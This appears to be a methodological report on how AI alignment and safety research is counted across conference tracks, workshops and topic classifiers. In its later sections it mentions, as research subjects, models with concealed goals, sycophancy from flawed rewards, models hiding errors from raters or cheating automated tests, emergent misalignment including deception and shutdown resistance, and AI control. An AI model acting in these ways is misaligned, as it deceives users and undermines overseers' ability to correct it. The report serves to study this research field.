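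The alignment track also seems to have been smaller. Its papers fill 586 pages of the 2025 proceedings, or about 65 papers assuming an average of nine pages each. The first entry in the table of contents published by AAAI (2025) is SafeInfer, which has "Safety Alignment" in its title.

Relabelling explains only a small part of the change at AAAI, because the track's scope, chairs, criteria and apparently its size all changed with its name. Counting special-track papers by label would still mislead. It would show alignment rising from zero papers in 2024 to about 65 in 2025, although a handful of the 2024 papers already qualified as alignment work. It would also suggest that work on formal verification had stopped, although researchers could still submit it to the main track.

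AAAI wrote that it wanted to bring these problems to the forefront of research and present them as fundamental questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". The track was partly an attempt to encourage more of this work, so its existence is weak evidence of how much researchers were already doing.

### ICLR's submission category

Researchers who submit a paper to ICLR choose a primary area from a list of about twenty on the submission form. In 2025 and 2026, one option was "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations". ICLR's public calls for papers for 2024, 2025 and 2026 instead list "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy", so the calls alone don't show that ICLR adopted the word "alignment".

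The ICLR submission form added "alignment" to the category's name between the 2024 and 2025 conferences. The old name appears in a dataset of accepted ICLR 2024 papers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, which records the area that each paper's authors chose. The new name appears in the records for ICLR 2025, whose submission site was due to open on 13 September 2024. Other options changed at about the same time. "Interpretability and explainable AI" replaced "visualization or interpretation of learned representations", and "foundation or frontier models, including LLMs" became a separate option. The organisers added "alignment" while revising the whole list for a field that language models had come to dominate.

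For papers on privacy or fairness, the change is purely a relabelling. "Beyond Memorization: Violating Privacy via Inference with Large Language Models", an ICLR 2024 paper, studies whether a model can infer personal details from what someone writes. It was submitted under societal considerations. The equivalent choice a year later would have put it in a category whose name begins with "alignment".

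Papers can also move into an alignment category from other categories. "Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment", another ICLR 2024 paper, has "Alignment" in its title and among its keywords but was submitted under "generative models". The next year's submission form included a category with "alignment" in its name. If similar papers were submitted there instead, the category grew without any additional work on alignment.

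Many authors didn't switch, though. Among 100 of the highest-scoring submissions to ICLR 2025, eight have a form of "align" as a separate word in the title.

| ICLR 2025 submission (short title) | Area the authors chose | What is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep | alignment, fairness, safety… | a model with safety rules |
| MAP: Multi-Human-Value Alignment Palette | alignment, fairness, safety… | a model with several human values |
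| A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment | alignment, fairness, safety… | a model with intended behaviour |
| Spread Preference Annotation | generative models | a model with human preferences |
| Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based… Alignment | foundation or frontier models | a model with human preferences |
| Judge Decoding | foundation or frontier models | one model's output with another's |
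| Representation Alignment for Generation | generative models | internal representations |
| Learning and aligning single-neuron invariance manifolds | neuroscience and cognitive science | responses of brain cells |

Five of the eight titles use the word in the AI sense or the training sense, but only three of those papers are in the alignment category. The other two are about preference tuning, which people who work on language models generally also study. The category contains six of the 100 submissions, and three of them have no form of the word in their titles. One is about editing the facts stored in a model, another about when to trust a language model as a judge, and the third about whether a model's answers stay faithful to the documents it has retrieved. The category count of six is close to the title count of five, but only three papers are in both.

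A search turned up no official count by area for 2026, so the total here comes from a weak source, a post by the user root (2025) on a forum attached to a peer-review tool. The post, *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, reports 1,512 submissions in the category, or 7.69% of the 19,658 papers analysed. That made it the fourth-largest area, behind foundation models (3,962), applications to vision, audio and language (3,458) and generative models (1,841). ICLR (2026) gives an official total of 19,525 submissions and Paper Copilot a slightly higher one, but the share stays between 7.6% and 7.7% whichever total is used. The count of 1,512 is less certain, but anyone can check it because OpenReview publishes the area of each submission.

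The shortening of the label is more worrying than the arithmetic. The label names five things on the form, but only three in the forum post's table, "Alignment, Fairness, Safety". Further down, the post gives the same figure as "Safety & alignment 7.7%" and presents it as a sign that security is becoming a default part of design. Readers of that version cannot tell that the 7.7% includes privacy.

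The following six submissions from this category, taken from OpenReview's records for 2026, are examples and not a random sample.

| ICLR 2026 submission (short title) | Subject | Part of the label that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Games for AI Control | how to deploy a language model that may be working against its users | alignment, safety |
| Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF | a more stable form of preference tuning | alignment |
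| Treating Neural Image Compression via Modular Adversarial Optimization | attacks that make image-compression software produce worse pictures | safety, loosely |
| Latents-Inv | watermarks that survive attempts to remove or forge them | societal considerations |
| Universal Image Immunization | protecting photographs from unwanted AI editing | safety, privacy |
| FedSumUp | condensing data held on many small devices so that they need not share it | privacy |

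Only the first two papers are about alignment in the sense used in the field, and they are very different from each other. "Games for AI Control" treats the model as a possible adversary, while the RLHF paper improves a training method already in wide use. The image-compression and data-condensation papers are about security and privacy, and they are in the right category on the form. Six papers can't show what fraction of the 1,512 is about alignment. They do show that the total includes other kinds of work. It isn't an upper limit on the number of alignment papers either, because it leaves out preference-tuning papers submitted under language models or generative models.

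### "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" at language-processing conferences

The language-processing conferences use a narrower label. *Main Conference*, ACL's call for papers for 2026, lists 34 areas, counting its special theme, and one is "Safety and Alignment in LLMs". EMNLP, a sister conference on empirical methods in language processing, had an area of the same name in 2025.

ACL's label is more precise than ICLR's. It specifies LLMs, so it excludes papers on attacks on image compression. ACL also has a separate area for "Ethics, Bias, and Fairness", so a paper on gender stereotypes doesn't have to go under alignment. Machine translation has its own area too, where a paper on word alignment would naturally go. That separation matters most at ACL, the main venue for papers that use "alignment" in that older sense.

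The label still combines two topics. A paper on jailbreaks and a paper on a faster version of DPO could both fit under it, and a count of the area's papers can't separate them. The DPO paper could equally go under "Language Models" or "Machine Learning for NLP".

The three venues draw the boundary in different places, so their counts don't measure the same thing.

| Subject | AAAI, "AI Alignment" | ICLR, "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations" | ACL, "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" |
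|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | only through governance and participation | inside | separate area |
| Interpretability | inside | separate area | separate area |
| Privacy | not listed | inside | not listed |
| AI systems other than language models | inside | inside | outside |

The size of the alignment category depends heavily on what each venue includes in it. Interpretability had 689 submissions at ICLR 2026, according to the forum post. If ICLR counted them under alignment, as AAAI does, the category would grow from 1,512 to 2,201, or 11.2% of submissions. Removing fairness and privacy, as ACL's area names imply, would shrink it again, but nobody has published by how much. A chart of the three venues on one axis would mostly show differences in how they categorize papers.

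### Workshops

Workshops are one- or two-day meetings held alongside the main conference, and organisers propose them each year. They are easy to start, so their topics change quickly with fashion and new ideas. Five workshops from 2024 and 2025 at the three big machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICLR and the International Conference on Machine Learning, or ICML) show the range of meanings "alignment" has in workshop names. The list isn't complete.

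| Workshop | Conference | Sense of the word |
|---|---|---|
| Representational Alignment (Re-Align) | ICLR 2024 and 2025 | whether brains and neural networks encode things alike |
| Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment | ICML 2024 | training on human judgements |
| Aligning Reinforcement Learning Experimentalists and Theorists | ICML 2024 | ordinary English: getting two groups of researchers to work together |
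| Pluralistic Alignment | NeurIPS 2024 | making AI respect values that differ between people |
| Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment | ICLR 2025 | fitting AI to people, and helping people adapt to AI |

A search for "align" in workshop names would return all five workshops in the table, but only three of them concern AI alignment. It would also miss workshops that cover the subject under another name. The NeurIPS 2024 workshop on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) included alignment among its subjects and aimed to bring together researchers on AI safety and researchers on fairness and accountability. The ICML 2025 workshop on reliable and responsible foundation models opened its description with the "urgent need" for models to align with human values. With these two included, five of these workshops concern AI alignment, and the search would find three of them.

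Workshops on similar topics may use "responsible", "reliable", "trustworthy" or "alignment" in their names, and organisers choose between these words partly according to the audience they want. The name Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) suits a workshop that hopes to attract people who study fairness and might be put off by the word "alignment". If its organisers had renamed it "Aligned Language Models" the next year, a count of alignment workshops by name would have risen by one, even with the same speakers and papers.

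By 2026, "alignment" had become an ordinary subject heading. The ICLR blog lists "Alignments" among the topics of that year's workshops, alongside agentic systems and continual learning. One of the workshops covers lifelong agents, AI systems that "continuously learn, align, and evolve" while in use. Its organisers list "long-term alignment with human values" as one requirement, so alignment here means something a system has to maintain after training, as it learns new skills.

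Workshop counts, like paper counts, need to be compared with the total. ICLR received 122 workshop proposals for 2025 and 151 for 2026, an increase of 24%, so an increase from four to five alignment workshops would only have kept pace. With numbers this small, one organiser's decision can also change the trend, so a yearly count of workshop names is better treated as anecdotal evidence than as a time series.

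### Nanotechnology as a precedent

Alignment can be compared to nanotechnology, another word that became fashionable in research. Chemists, physicists and materials scientists studied very small structures before the word was common, and funding later went to work that used it. Bibliometricians, who study science by counting publications, have measured the field several times, and their results are relevant to alignment in three ways.

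The name "nanotechnology" lagged behind the work it described. A search of the Science Citation Index for 1986 to 1995 found 912 papers with a broad set of nano-related terms but only 82 with "nanotechnology" itself, about 9% as many. In INSPEC, a database of physics and engineering, the figures were 3,208 and 584, or 18%. Scientists used words beginning with "nano" much more readily than the name of the field, and the InstructGPT and DPO abstracts follow the same pattern with "align".

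A study of the 100 most frequent terms in the titles of nanotechnology papers found that only 5% of articles appeared in journals devoted to the subject at the time, so a count limited to those journals would have missed the other 95%. Counting only papers in AAAI's alignment track would similarly miss alignment papers published elsewhere. Counting everything in ICLR's broader category would include papers on other subjects.

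Third, a real change in content can accompany a fashion. The same study grouped the title terms into three periods: a formative one up to 1990, an early one from 1991 to 1998, and a current one after that. The early period brought in terms for depositing thin films, and the current one was full of terms for carbon nanotubes and nanoparticles. Merely adding "nano" to old titles would not have produced that shift. But the study also found that about 85% of the research was multidisciplinary and that it was spread across many parent disciplines, so some of them may have renamed existing work.

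These studies measured vocabulary, the mix of disciplines and the size of the field, not relabelling itself, and their results depended on the method. A later search strategy, which combined several modules of keywords with a two-step process for including and excluding papers, identified more than 406,000 nanotechnology papers from 1990 to mid-2006. That count isn't comparable with the 912, since the years and the definition both differ, but it could not have been predicted from the 912 either. Scholars also disagreed about whether nanotechnology was an interdisciplinary field, and a review of their debates examined whether their methods partly explained the disagreement.

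A direct test would compare the researchers who published in AAAI's safety track in 2024 with those who published in its alignment track in 2025. AAAI's 2024 list gives author names for all 109 papers in the safety track, and the 2025 proceedings give them for the alignment track. If people who wrote about certified robustness in 2024 published similar papers with new introductions in the alignment track a year later, the new track relabelled existing work. If they went back to the main track and other people filled the alignment track, AAAI started something new. Matching the names would take an afternoon, and reading the papers by people who appear in both years would take perhaps a week.

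## Classifying papers by topic: why safety's share is 2% in one study and 8% in another

The word "alignment" and the name of a conference track are both unreliable guides to what a paper is about. A topic classifier is a model that assigns a paper to a subject based on its title and abstract.

One classifier puts AI safety, the wider topic that includes alignment, at about 2% of AI research, and another puts it at 8% of papers at leading machine learning conferences. Most of the gap comes from the years covered, because the 2% pools 2018 to 2023 and the 8% is for 2026 alone. Over the years that both classifiers cover, the second gives a smaller share than the first.

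### What a classifier gets wrong

The keyword formula, share = t·r + (1 − t)·f, also applies to a classifier. Here r (recall) is the chance that the classifier flags an on-topic paper, and f (the false-alarm rate) is the chance that it flags an off-topic one. Because a classifier uses many clues, r and f depend much less on whether authors use a particular word. It can flag the InstructGPT abstract, which never uses the noun "alignment", and reject a translation paper that uses it five times.

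A classifier trained on recent papers may still recognise recent vocabulary better than older vocabulary, so r differs between years and the count shows a trend that isn't in the research. People also have to define the topic and label the examples, and they disagree about where AI safety ends. A keyword search has the advantage that anyone can read its rule.

Before classifiers, researchers used longer search queries to find safety papers. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, wrote separate searches for eleven areas, including interpretability, value alignment and reward hacking, and adjusted them in the Scopus database until about 90% of a sample of the results were on topic. They dropped some areas, such as verifiability, because no query gave clean results. This procedure checks only precision, so a change in recall could still distort the trend. They found strong growth up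 to 2019, with interpretability and explainability contributing the most. A definition of safety that includes explainability therefore starts from a large base, which affects the comparison below.

### ETO's definition of AI safety research

The 2% figure comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). ETO publishes the Research Almanac, a public dashboard of trends in AI and related fields. ETO found no authoritative definition of AI safety research, so it wrote one. Research qualifies if it focuses on making AI systems do what they are meant to do, with minimal harmful side effects, once deployed in the real world.

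ETO's list of safety topics includes robustness to hostile or unfamiliar inputs, explainability, unwanted bias, reward specification, alignment with human values and intentions, monitoring and control, testing in deployment, and training for users and developers.

More surprisingly, the criteria exclude research agendas, philosophical arguments about what fairness means, studies of how large-scale AI might destabilise governments, and most work on privacy. Papers on public policy and papers that mainly reframe a problem are "less likely" to qualify. Much of the early alignment community's writing would fail on one of these grounds.

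The three invented abstracts from the first section all contain "alignment", but ETO's definition gives different results for them. It excludes the study of vision models and human similarity judgements, which isn't about making a deployed system work properly. It clearly includes the paper about a model with a hidden goal. The DPO variant is borderline, because the definition lists alignment with human intentions but also counts an emphasis on benchmark gains as a sign that a paper doesn't belong.

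### Training on weak labels

ETO's corpus holds over 280 million scholarly articles, and nobody can label enough of them by hand to train a model. ETO instead used weak supervision, which annotates training data automatically using sources of labels that are noisy but easy to obtain (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, *Stronger Than You Think*, 2025). ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus describes the steps.

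1. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles that might concern AI safety and marked each one as relevant or not.
2. ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and split the data into 15% for development, 15% for validation and 70% for training.
3. Using the development set, it wrote 83 labelling functions. A labelling function is a small rule that votes "safety" or "not safety", or abstains. Of these, 69 matched keywords, text patterns or time intervals, and 14 used clusters of similar articles.
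4. The rules' combined votes gave each article a weak label.
5. ETO trained a logistic regression model, a simple statistical classifier, on the weak labels and tested it on the validation set.

Suppose a paper's abstract describes a test of whether a pedestrian detector trained in sunshine still works in fog. A rule that is right 80% of the time labels the paper "safety" because the abstract contains the phrase "distribution shift". Another, right 74% of the time, labels it "safety" because of the word "robust". A third, right 90% of the time, labels it "not safety" because it is in a traffic engineering journal. These accuracies correspond to odds of 4, 2.85 and 9 to 1. If the rules err independently and the paper starts at even odds, the odds that it is about safety are 4 × 2.85 ÷ 9, or about 1.27 to 1. This is a probability of 56%, so the paper narrowly gets a weak label of "safety".

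ETO kept a rule only if its precision on the development set was at least 74%. In validation, the finished model as a whole had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%, so roughly one in four of the articles it flagged was not about safety, and it missed about one in five of the articles that were.

Part of this error comes from the definition. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles a second time, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, since two annotators who each marked 31% of the articles as relevant at random would agree 57% of the time.

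The 31% comes from ETO's own test scores. ETO reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 76.3% for the safety articles and 82.5% averaged over both classes. Given the precision and recall above, these scores are possible only if about 31% of the validation articles were about safety and the model wrongly flagged about 13% of the others.

A false-alarm rate of 13% can't hold for AI research in general, because the model flags only 2% or 3% of all AI articles. The validation set was harder to classify than the full corpus because staff had chosen many of its articles as possibly being about safety, while much of the AI literature is on subjects that are easy to reject, such as forecasting crop yields. But safety articles are so rare in the full corpus that even a small false-alarm rate matters. If 1% of AI articles were really about safety, a false-alarm rate of 1.2% would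 produce a measured share of 2%, and only 40% of the flagged articles would be on topic. The validation score of 73% isn't enough to tell whether this is the case. ETO warns that the model produces some false positives and that its totals are estimates.

### Publication year as a clue

ETO lists publication year among the heuristics behind the rules. Using the year is reasonable for sorting single articles, since the field is young and an article from 2011 is unlikely to belong to it. It is awkward for measuring growth, because it may produce some of the trend that the classifier is used to measure.

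The pedestrian detector abstract gets opposite labels depending on its date. If the article is recent and the year rule abstains, the probability that it is a safety paper stays at 56%. If it is old and the year rule, which is right 74% of the time, votes "not safety", the odds fall from 1.27 to 0.44 and the probability to 31%.

The final model might not be given the date, but the date could still affect its classifications. Old articles would more often be labeled negative, so the model would learn to treat words typical of old articles as evidence that a paper is not about safety.

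How much the year rules distort the growth figure depends on their direction and cut-off dates. They probably count against old articles, because of the 74% floor on precision. A rule that labels recent articles as safety would rarely reach 74%, since most recent AI articles are about something else, while a rule that labels old articles as not safety would pass easily, since about 69% of the articles were off topic to begin with. A cut-off of 2014, for example, would barely affect a comparison of 2018 with 2023, but a cut-off of 2019 would lower the 2018 figure and inflate the growth.

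Even in the bad case, the effect need not be large. Suppose safety's true share is 2% in both years and f is 0.4%, but recall is 60% in 2018 and 80% in 2023. The measured share then rises from 1.6% to 2.0%, which is 25% growth with no change in the true share. Removing that from ETO's 312% growth would leave about 230%, so the field would still have more than tripled.

Anyone can test this, because ETO publishes its article-level labels for OpenAlex, as ETO's *Documentation* for the dataset explains. A researcher could draw flagged and unflagged articles from 2018 and 2023, hide the dates, and classify them by hand. A large difference in precision or recall between the two years would show that the classifier had produced part of the growth.

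### ETO's totals in three editions

ETO has published its safety figures for three overlapping periods. The latest are on its Almanac pages for AI safety and for AI as a whole, which give counts and percentages by country. The totals marked "calculated" are the counts divided by the percentages.

| Years covered | Safety articles | Share of AI research | Safety articles with US authors |
|---|---|---|---|
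| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 2% | 40% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% | 30% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (calculated) | about 3% (calculated) | 21% |

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports that AI safety research grew 315% between 2017 and 2022, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports 312% growth between 2018 and 2023, with an especially big jump in 2023. Yearly output roughly quadrupled in both periods, but safety's share of all AI research stayed small because AI research was growing too.

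The increase from 2% to 3% is smaller than it looks. ETO's *The state of global AI research* counts about 1.2 million AI articles for 2017 to 2022, so the 30,000 safety articles were 2.5% of the total, which ETO reported as 2%. The calculated share for 2019 to 2024 is 3.1%.

The last column shows that the editions aren't strictly comparable. The percentages imply about 13,500 safety articles with US authors in 2018–2023, but ETO's table for 2019–2024 lists 11,829, about 12% fewer. The later period drops 2018 and adds 2024, and US output of safety articles grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so the count should have risen. The data must have changed. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says the latest edition uses an improved corpus with more accurate records of authors' affiliations. Because of this revision, the editions can't be joined into a time series.

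### The fall that wasn't there

ETO also cautions that the most recent two years in its corpus may be substantially incomplete, because databases take time to add new articles. The missing articles would lower growth figures, whereas the year rules may raise them. An earlier study shows how misleading counts for the most recent years can be.

Besides the forum posts and preprints mentioned in the first section, Kirchner and colleagues' 2022 dataset holds 1,326 posts from blogs and personal websites, 582 wiki entries, 494 transcripts of talks and interviews, 420 newsletter summaries, 372 reports and articles published elsewhere, and 23 books. When they plotted the two largest sources by year, the number of Alignment Forum posts kept rising, but the number of arXiv preprints dropped sharply after 2019. Taken literally, the drop would mean that researchers were writing far fewer alignment papers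 just as language models were becoming useful.

This happened because the researchers had started from a 2020 bibliography and added newer papers from other lists and their own reading. Much of that material was out of date, so recent preprints were missing.

To fill the gap, they trained a classifier. They converted each title and abstract into 768 numbers representing its meaning, then fitted a logistic regression to tell the 707 alignment preprints from 1,679 other preprints that those papers cited. Its AUC on held-out papers was 0.75, meaning that it ranked a random alignment paper above a random one of the others three times out of four. They ran it on every paper in arXiv's main AI section and kept those that scored above 75%. This added 4,621 papers, more than six times the original collection, and the arXiv count then grew about as fast as the forum's.

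The correction is convincing about the direction, since an old bibliography will lack new papers, but much less so about the amount. Kirchner and colleagues tested the classifier on alignment papers, the papers those cite, and articles on quantum physics, which are easy to reject. They chose the 75% threshold partly by inspecting individual papers, and a different threshold would have given a different total. With an AUC of 0.75, the classifier could also wrongly count many ordinary reinforcement learning papers as alignment papers.

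### An LLM reads three conferences

The 8% comes from the AI Safety Research Tracker, a website and public dataset released in mid-2026. Its creators gave the title and abstract of every paper accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026, and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025, to DeepSeek V4 Flash, a large language model. That made 55,794 papers. The LLM put each one into one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning the safety of frontier models and the problem of misalignment
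- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities, which covers everything else

It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subtopics and scored how central safety was to it.

This method needs no hand-labelled training set. The definition is in the prompt, so changing it means rewriting a paragraph and running the model again. ETO now uses a similar method for two newer topics, LLMs and chip design, though its safety classifier still uses weak supervision.

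| Conference year | Classed as safety | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The share grew most between 2023 and 2024, when it nearly tripled. Researchers wrote most of the papers for the 2024 conferences in the year or so after ChatGPT's release. The share then grew by about 46% in 2025 and 37% in 2026.

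The 2026 figure is incomplete because NeurIPS takes place at the end of the year. The three conferences have similar safety shares, so adding NeurIPS probably won't change the 8.3% much, but it will raise the count well beyond 999.

The tracker leaves out workshops, preprints, rejected papers and blog posts, where a large part of safety research appears, so its creators describe it as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research. They call the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes fuzzy, and they adjusted the prompt repeatedly until the results looked fair by their own criteria. They considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk but decided that LLMs judge it poorly and that people can disagree about it. A paper on a narrow problem only loosely tied to serious risks can therefore count in full.

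They publish the prompts and the model's reasoning for every paper, which makes individual errors easy to find, but they don't report precision or recall. Their table shows that the model flagged 9 of 2,701 papers in 2019, so its false-alarm rate that year was at most 0.33%. The rate could be higher for recent years, when many abstracts about ordinary language-model work include a sentence on safety.

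Recall in the early years is a bigger worry. A model whose training text on AI safety is mostly recent may miss a 2019 paper that describes the same problem in older language. If just 20 of the 2,692 papers from 2019 that it rejected were about safety, the true count for that year was 29 instead of 9, and growth up to 2025 was 26-fold instead of 83-fold.

### Splitting the growth

The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 744 in 2025, or about 83-fold. Part of that rise came from the growth of the conferences, and it is easy to separate out, because a count is the total number of papers multiplied by the share:

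$$\frac{744}{9} = \frac{12{,}249}{2{,}701} \times \frac{6.07\%}{0.333\%} \approx 4.5 \times 18.2$$

The conferences accepted 4.5 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, and each paper was 18 times as likely to be about safety. Together, these changes brought the number of safety papers to 744 in 2025. There would have been about 41 if safety had kept its 2019 share, and about 164 if the share had grown but the conferences had stayed at their 2019 size.

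Starting from 2022 is more reliable because that year's count is 48 papers instead of 9, and it matches the period when the AI sense of "alignment" spread. From 2022 to 2025 the count grew 15.5-fold, as the number of accepted papers grew 2.5-fold and the share grew 6.3-fold. The growth in the share is the better sign of rising interest, though it doesn't show whether researchers took up safety or began to describe the same work as safety.

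### Comparing the same years

ETO's 2% is an average over 2018 to 2023, when safety research started small and was growing quickly by the end. The tracker's 8.3% comes from its highest single year. Pooling the tracker's years to match ETO's periods as closely as possible gives a very different result.

| Period | Tracker: three conferences | ETO: all English-language AI research |
|---|---|---|
| to 2023 | 0.9% (2019–2023) | about 2% (2018–2023) |
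| 2019–2024 | 1.9% | about 3% |
| 2025 | 6.1% | not covered |
| 2026 | 8.3% | not covered |

From 2019 to 2024, the tracker found 585 safety papers among 31,566. ETO estimates about 56,000 safety articles out of roughly 1.84 million for the same years. The tracker's share is lower than ETO's in any period they have in common, and the 8% looks larger only because it covers more recent papers.

Even when the years are matched, the shares differ because the two studies define safety differently and draw on different sets of papers. ETO counts work on bias and explainability that the tracker puts in its other classes, which raises ETO's share. A broader definition also raises the share at conferences. Roytburg and Miller counted ethics papers together with safety papers and got 6.3%, while the tracker's pooled share for the same years, 2020 to 2025, is 3.2%. Their list of conferences is longer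 and includes workshops, so the definition doesn't explain all of that difference.

The choice of corpus probably has the opposite effect. The three conferences published fewer than 2% of the AI articles that ETO counts. The rest come from journals, smaller conferences and preprint servers, and many apply existing methods to some other field. Medicine accounts for nearly 200,000 of them, or about 10%. A team that trains a model to read chest X-rays usually has little reason to write about safety, unless it is explaining the model's decisions to doctors. The mix of countries matters too. In ETO's tables for 2019 to 2024, safety makes up 4.5% of AI articles with US authors, 1.5% of those with Chinese authors and 1.2% of those with Indian authors.

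The definition also affects how fast the topic appears to grow. Robustness, fairness and explainability were established subjects by 2019, so if the definition includes them, safety's share starts high and rises slowly. In ETO's data, US safety articles grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024 and US AI articles by 35%, so safety's share of US research rose by less than a quarter. Its share of Chinese research roughly doubled. In the tracker's conference data, safety's share rose more than 12-fold over the same years.

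Silva's classifier, which also used an LLM and a narrow definition, found shares close to the tracker's, at 0.5% for 2020 and 6.4% for 2025 compared with 0.7% and 6.1%. This is a weaker check than an independent measurement would be, because both corpora include ICLR and NeurIPS and LLMs may share blind spots. Still, the agreement suggests that the choice of model and prompt matters less than the choice of definition, corpus and years.

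## Preference tuning and catastrophic risk: the share of each

No published count of papers that use the word "alignment" separates preference tuning from research on catastrophic risk. The tracker's 8.3% for 2026 could therefore be mostly work on better ways to train chatbots or mostly research on AI that escapes human control. The tracker's subtopics, a few hand-coded reviews and the contents of one conference track give partial answers, all of which depend on where one draws the line between the two categories.

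### A rule for sorting papers

Two yes-or-no questions are enough to sort a paper.

1. Does it develop, analyse, test or attack a way of training a model on human or AI judgements of which outputs are better? If so, it is about preference tuning.
2. Does its main result bear on a way AI could cause very large or irreversible harm, such as a model deceiving its overseers, people losing the ability to correct or stop a system, or a model helping someone make a biological weapon? If so, it is catastrophic-risk research.

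A paper can get a yes to both questions or to neither. Only the work counts, so a reader should ignore every sentence in the abstract about why the subject matters. Otherwise a DPO paper that opens with a line about superintelligence would count as catastrophic-risk research.

The three invented abstracts from the first section are easy to classify, though real papers are often harder. The study of vision models is about neither preference tuning nor catastrophic risk, and the paper on a DPO variant is about preference tuning only. The third paper is about both, because it tests whether preference tuning removes a goal that the model conceals.

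A paper on a faster variant of direct preference optimization (DPO) counts as preference tuning only, because the method trains a model on comparisons between responses, and a shorter training run has no bearing on whether the model deceives anyone. Possible future uses of the method to train safer models don't count, since by that standard research on faster chips would be alignment research too.

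A study of models exploiting a flawed reward can be counted under either preference tuning or catastrophic risk. If labellers choose an answer that agrees with the user over a correct answer that doesn't 62% of the time, a reward model fitted to those choices scores the agreeing answer about half a point higher. The optimal solution for the last stage of RLHF multiplies the starting model's odds of agreeing by exp(gap/β), where the gap is that difference in score and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the two answers start equally likely and β is 0.1, the tuned model agrees with the user 99.3% of the time. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the general effect, in which continued training concentrates probability on a narrow peak of the reward. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) gives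 sycophancy, or agreeing with users regardless of the truth, as an example of what a reward model built on subjective judgements can encourage.

A paper that measures this flattery is only about preference tuning. A paper showing that models learn to hide their mistakes from human raters is about both preference tuning and catastrophic risk, because the raters are the oversight. If the flawed reward comes from a program that checks whether code runs, nobody judges which output is better, so the paper isn't about preference tuning. It would still be catastrophic-risk research if it tested whether models that learn to cheat the checker go on to subvert other kinds of supervision.

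Research on supervising a model stronger than its supervisor usually counts as research on catastrophic risk, because it bears on whether people could train systems whose work they cannot check. In a common set-up, a small model stands in for the human and a large model for the more capable system. If the small model labels 70% of problems correctly, and the large model gets 80% right after training on those labels but 90% after training on correct ones, weak supervision has recovered half the gap between 70% and 90%. Such research is also preference tuning if the small model's labels are comparisons between answers. But a company might have a small model label data just to save money, and a paper about that isn't about catastrophic risk.

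Readers are most likely to disagree about how to classify safety tuning against harmful requests. *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (Alami, Almansoori and colleagues, 2024) applied several preference-tuning methods to Falcon 11B, an open language model. The model's overall safety score, as judged by an automatic classifier, rose from 57.64% to 99.90%, and its average toxicity under adversarial prompts fell from over 0.6 to below 0.07. Under the rule, the paper counts as preference tuning but not as catastrophic-risk research, because the scores cover harmful answers in general, most of which could not cause very large harm. A paper that trained a model to refuse help with nerve agents and then tried to get around the refusals would count as both.

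The usual labels for alignment work don't show how much of it concerns catastrophic risk. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes preference alignment, which might focus on tone, from value alignment, which focuses on viewpoint, and safety alignment, which sets hard limits on behaviour to prevent "catastrophic or harmful outputs". Safety alignment therefore includes preventing both insults and instructions for making a pathogen.

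Some safety tuning is not preference tuning. Researchers can train a model on refusals that people have written, without comparing any answers. This kind of supervised training is one of the earliest methods listed in *Latent Personality Alignment*. If the refusals concern ordinary harmful requests, the paper is about neither preference tuning nor catastrophic risk and belongs in a third column, even if its title includes "safety alignment".

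The last hard case is narrow fine-tuning that makes a model broadly harmful, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the best-known example, a model was trained on insecure code and then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a hand-compiled catalogue of research agendas, includes the subject. Shallow Review's website lists deception, resistance to shutdown and harmful advice among its effects. This is catastrophic-risk research but not preference tuning, because the training data are examples rather than comparisons. A paper that found only that narrow training weakens a model's refusals would belong under ordinary safety tuning.

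| Case | Preference tuning? | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster variant of DPO | yes | no |
| Flawed reward: the model flatters users | yes | no |
| Flawed reward: the model hides errors from raters | yes | yes |
| Flawed reward: the model cheats an automatic test | no | only if the paper is about subverting supervision |
| Weak supervisor, strong model | only if the labels are comparisons | yes, unless the aim is cheap labels |
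| Safety tuning on comparisons, general harms | yes | no |
| Safety tuning on written refusals, general harms | no | no |
| Narrow fine-tuning, broad harm | no | yes |

The rule's weak point is the phrase "very large". Two careful readers could disagree on whether a paper about automated fraud or hacking qualifies, so a count made with the rule should report doubtful cases separately.

### Subtopics in the tracker

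The AI Safety Research Tracker sorted its 2,328 safety papers into 17 subtopics and does not combine the subtopics into larger groups. The grouping in this table is a judgement made for this comparison, and other people might group the subtopics differently.

| Group | Subtopics and number of papers | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | alignment training 457 | 457 | 19.6% |
| Closest to catastrophic risk | scalable oversight 164, dangerous-capability evaluations 55, scheming and deception 34, agent foundations 27, control 9, model organisms 5, biorisk 3 | 297 | 12.8% |
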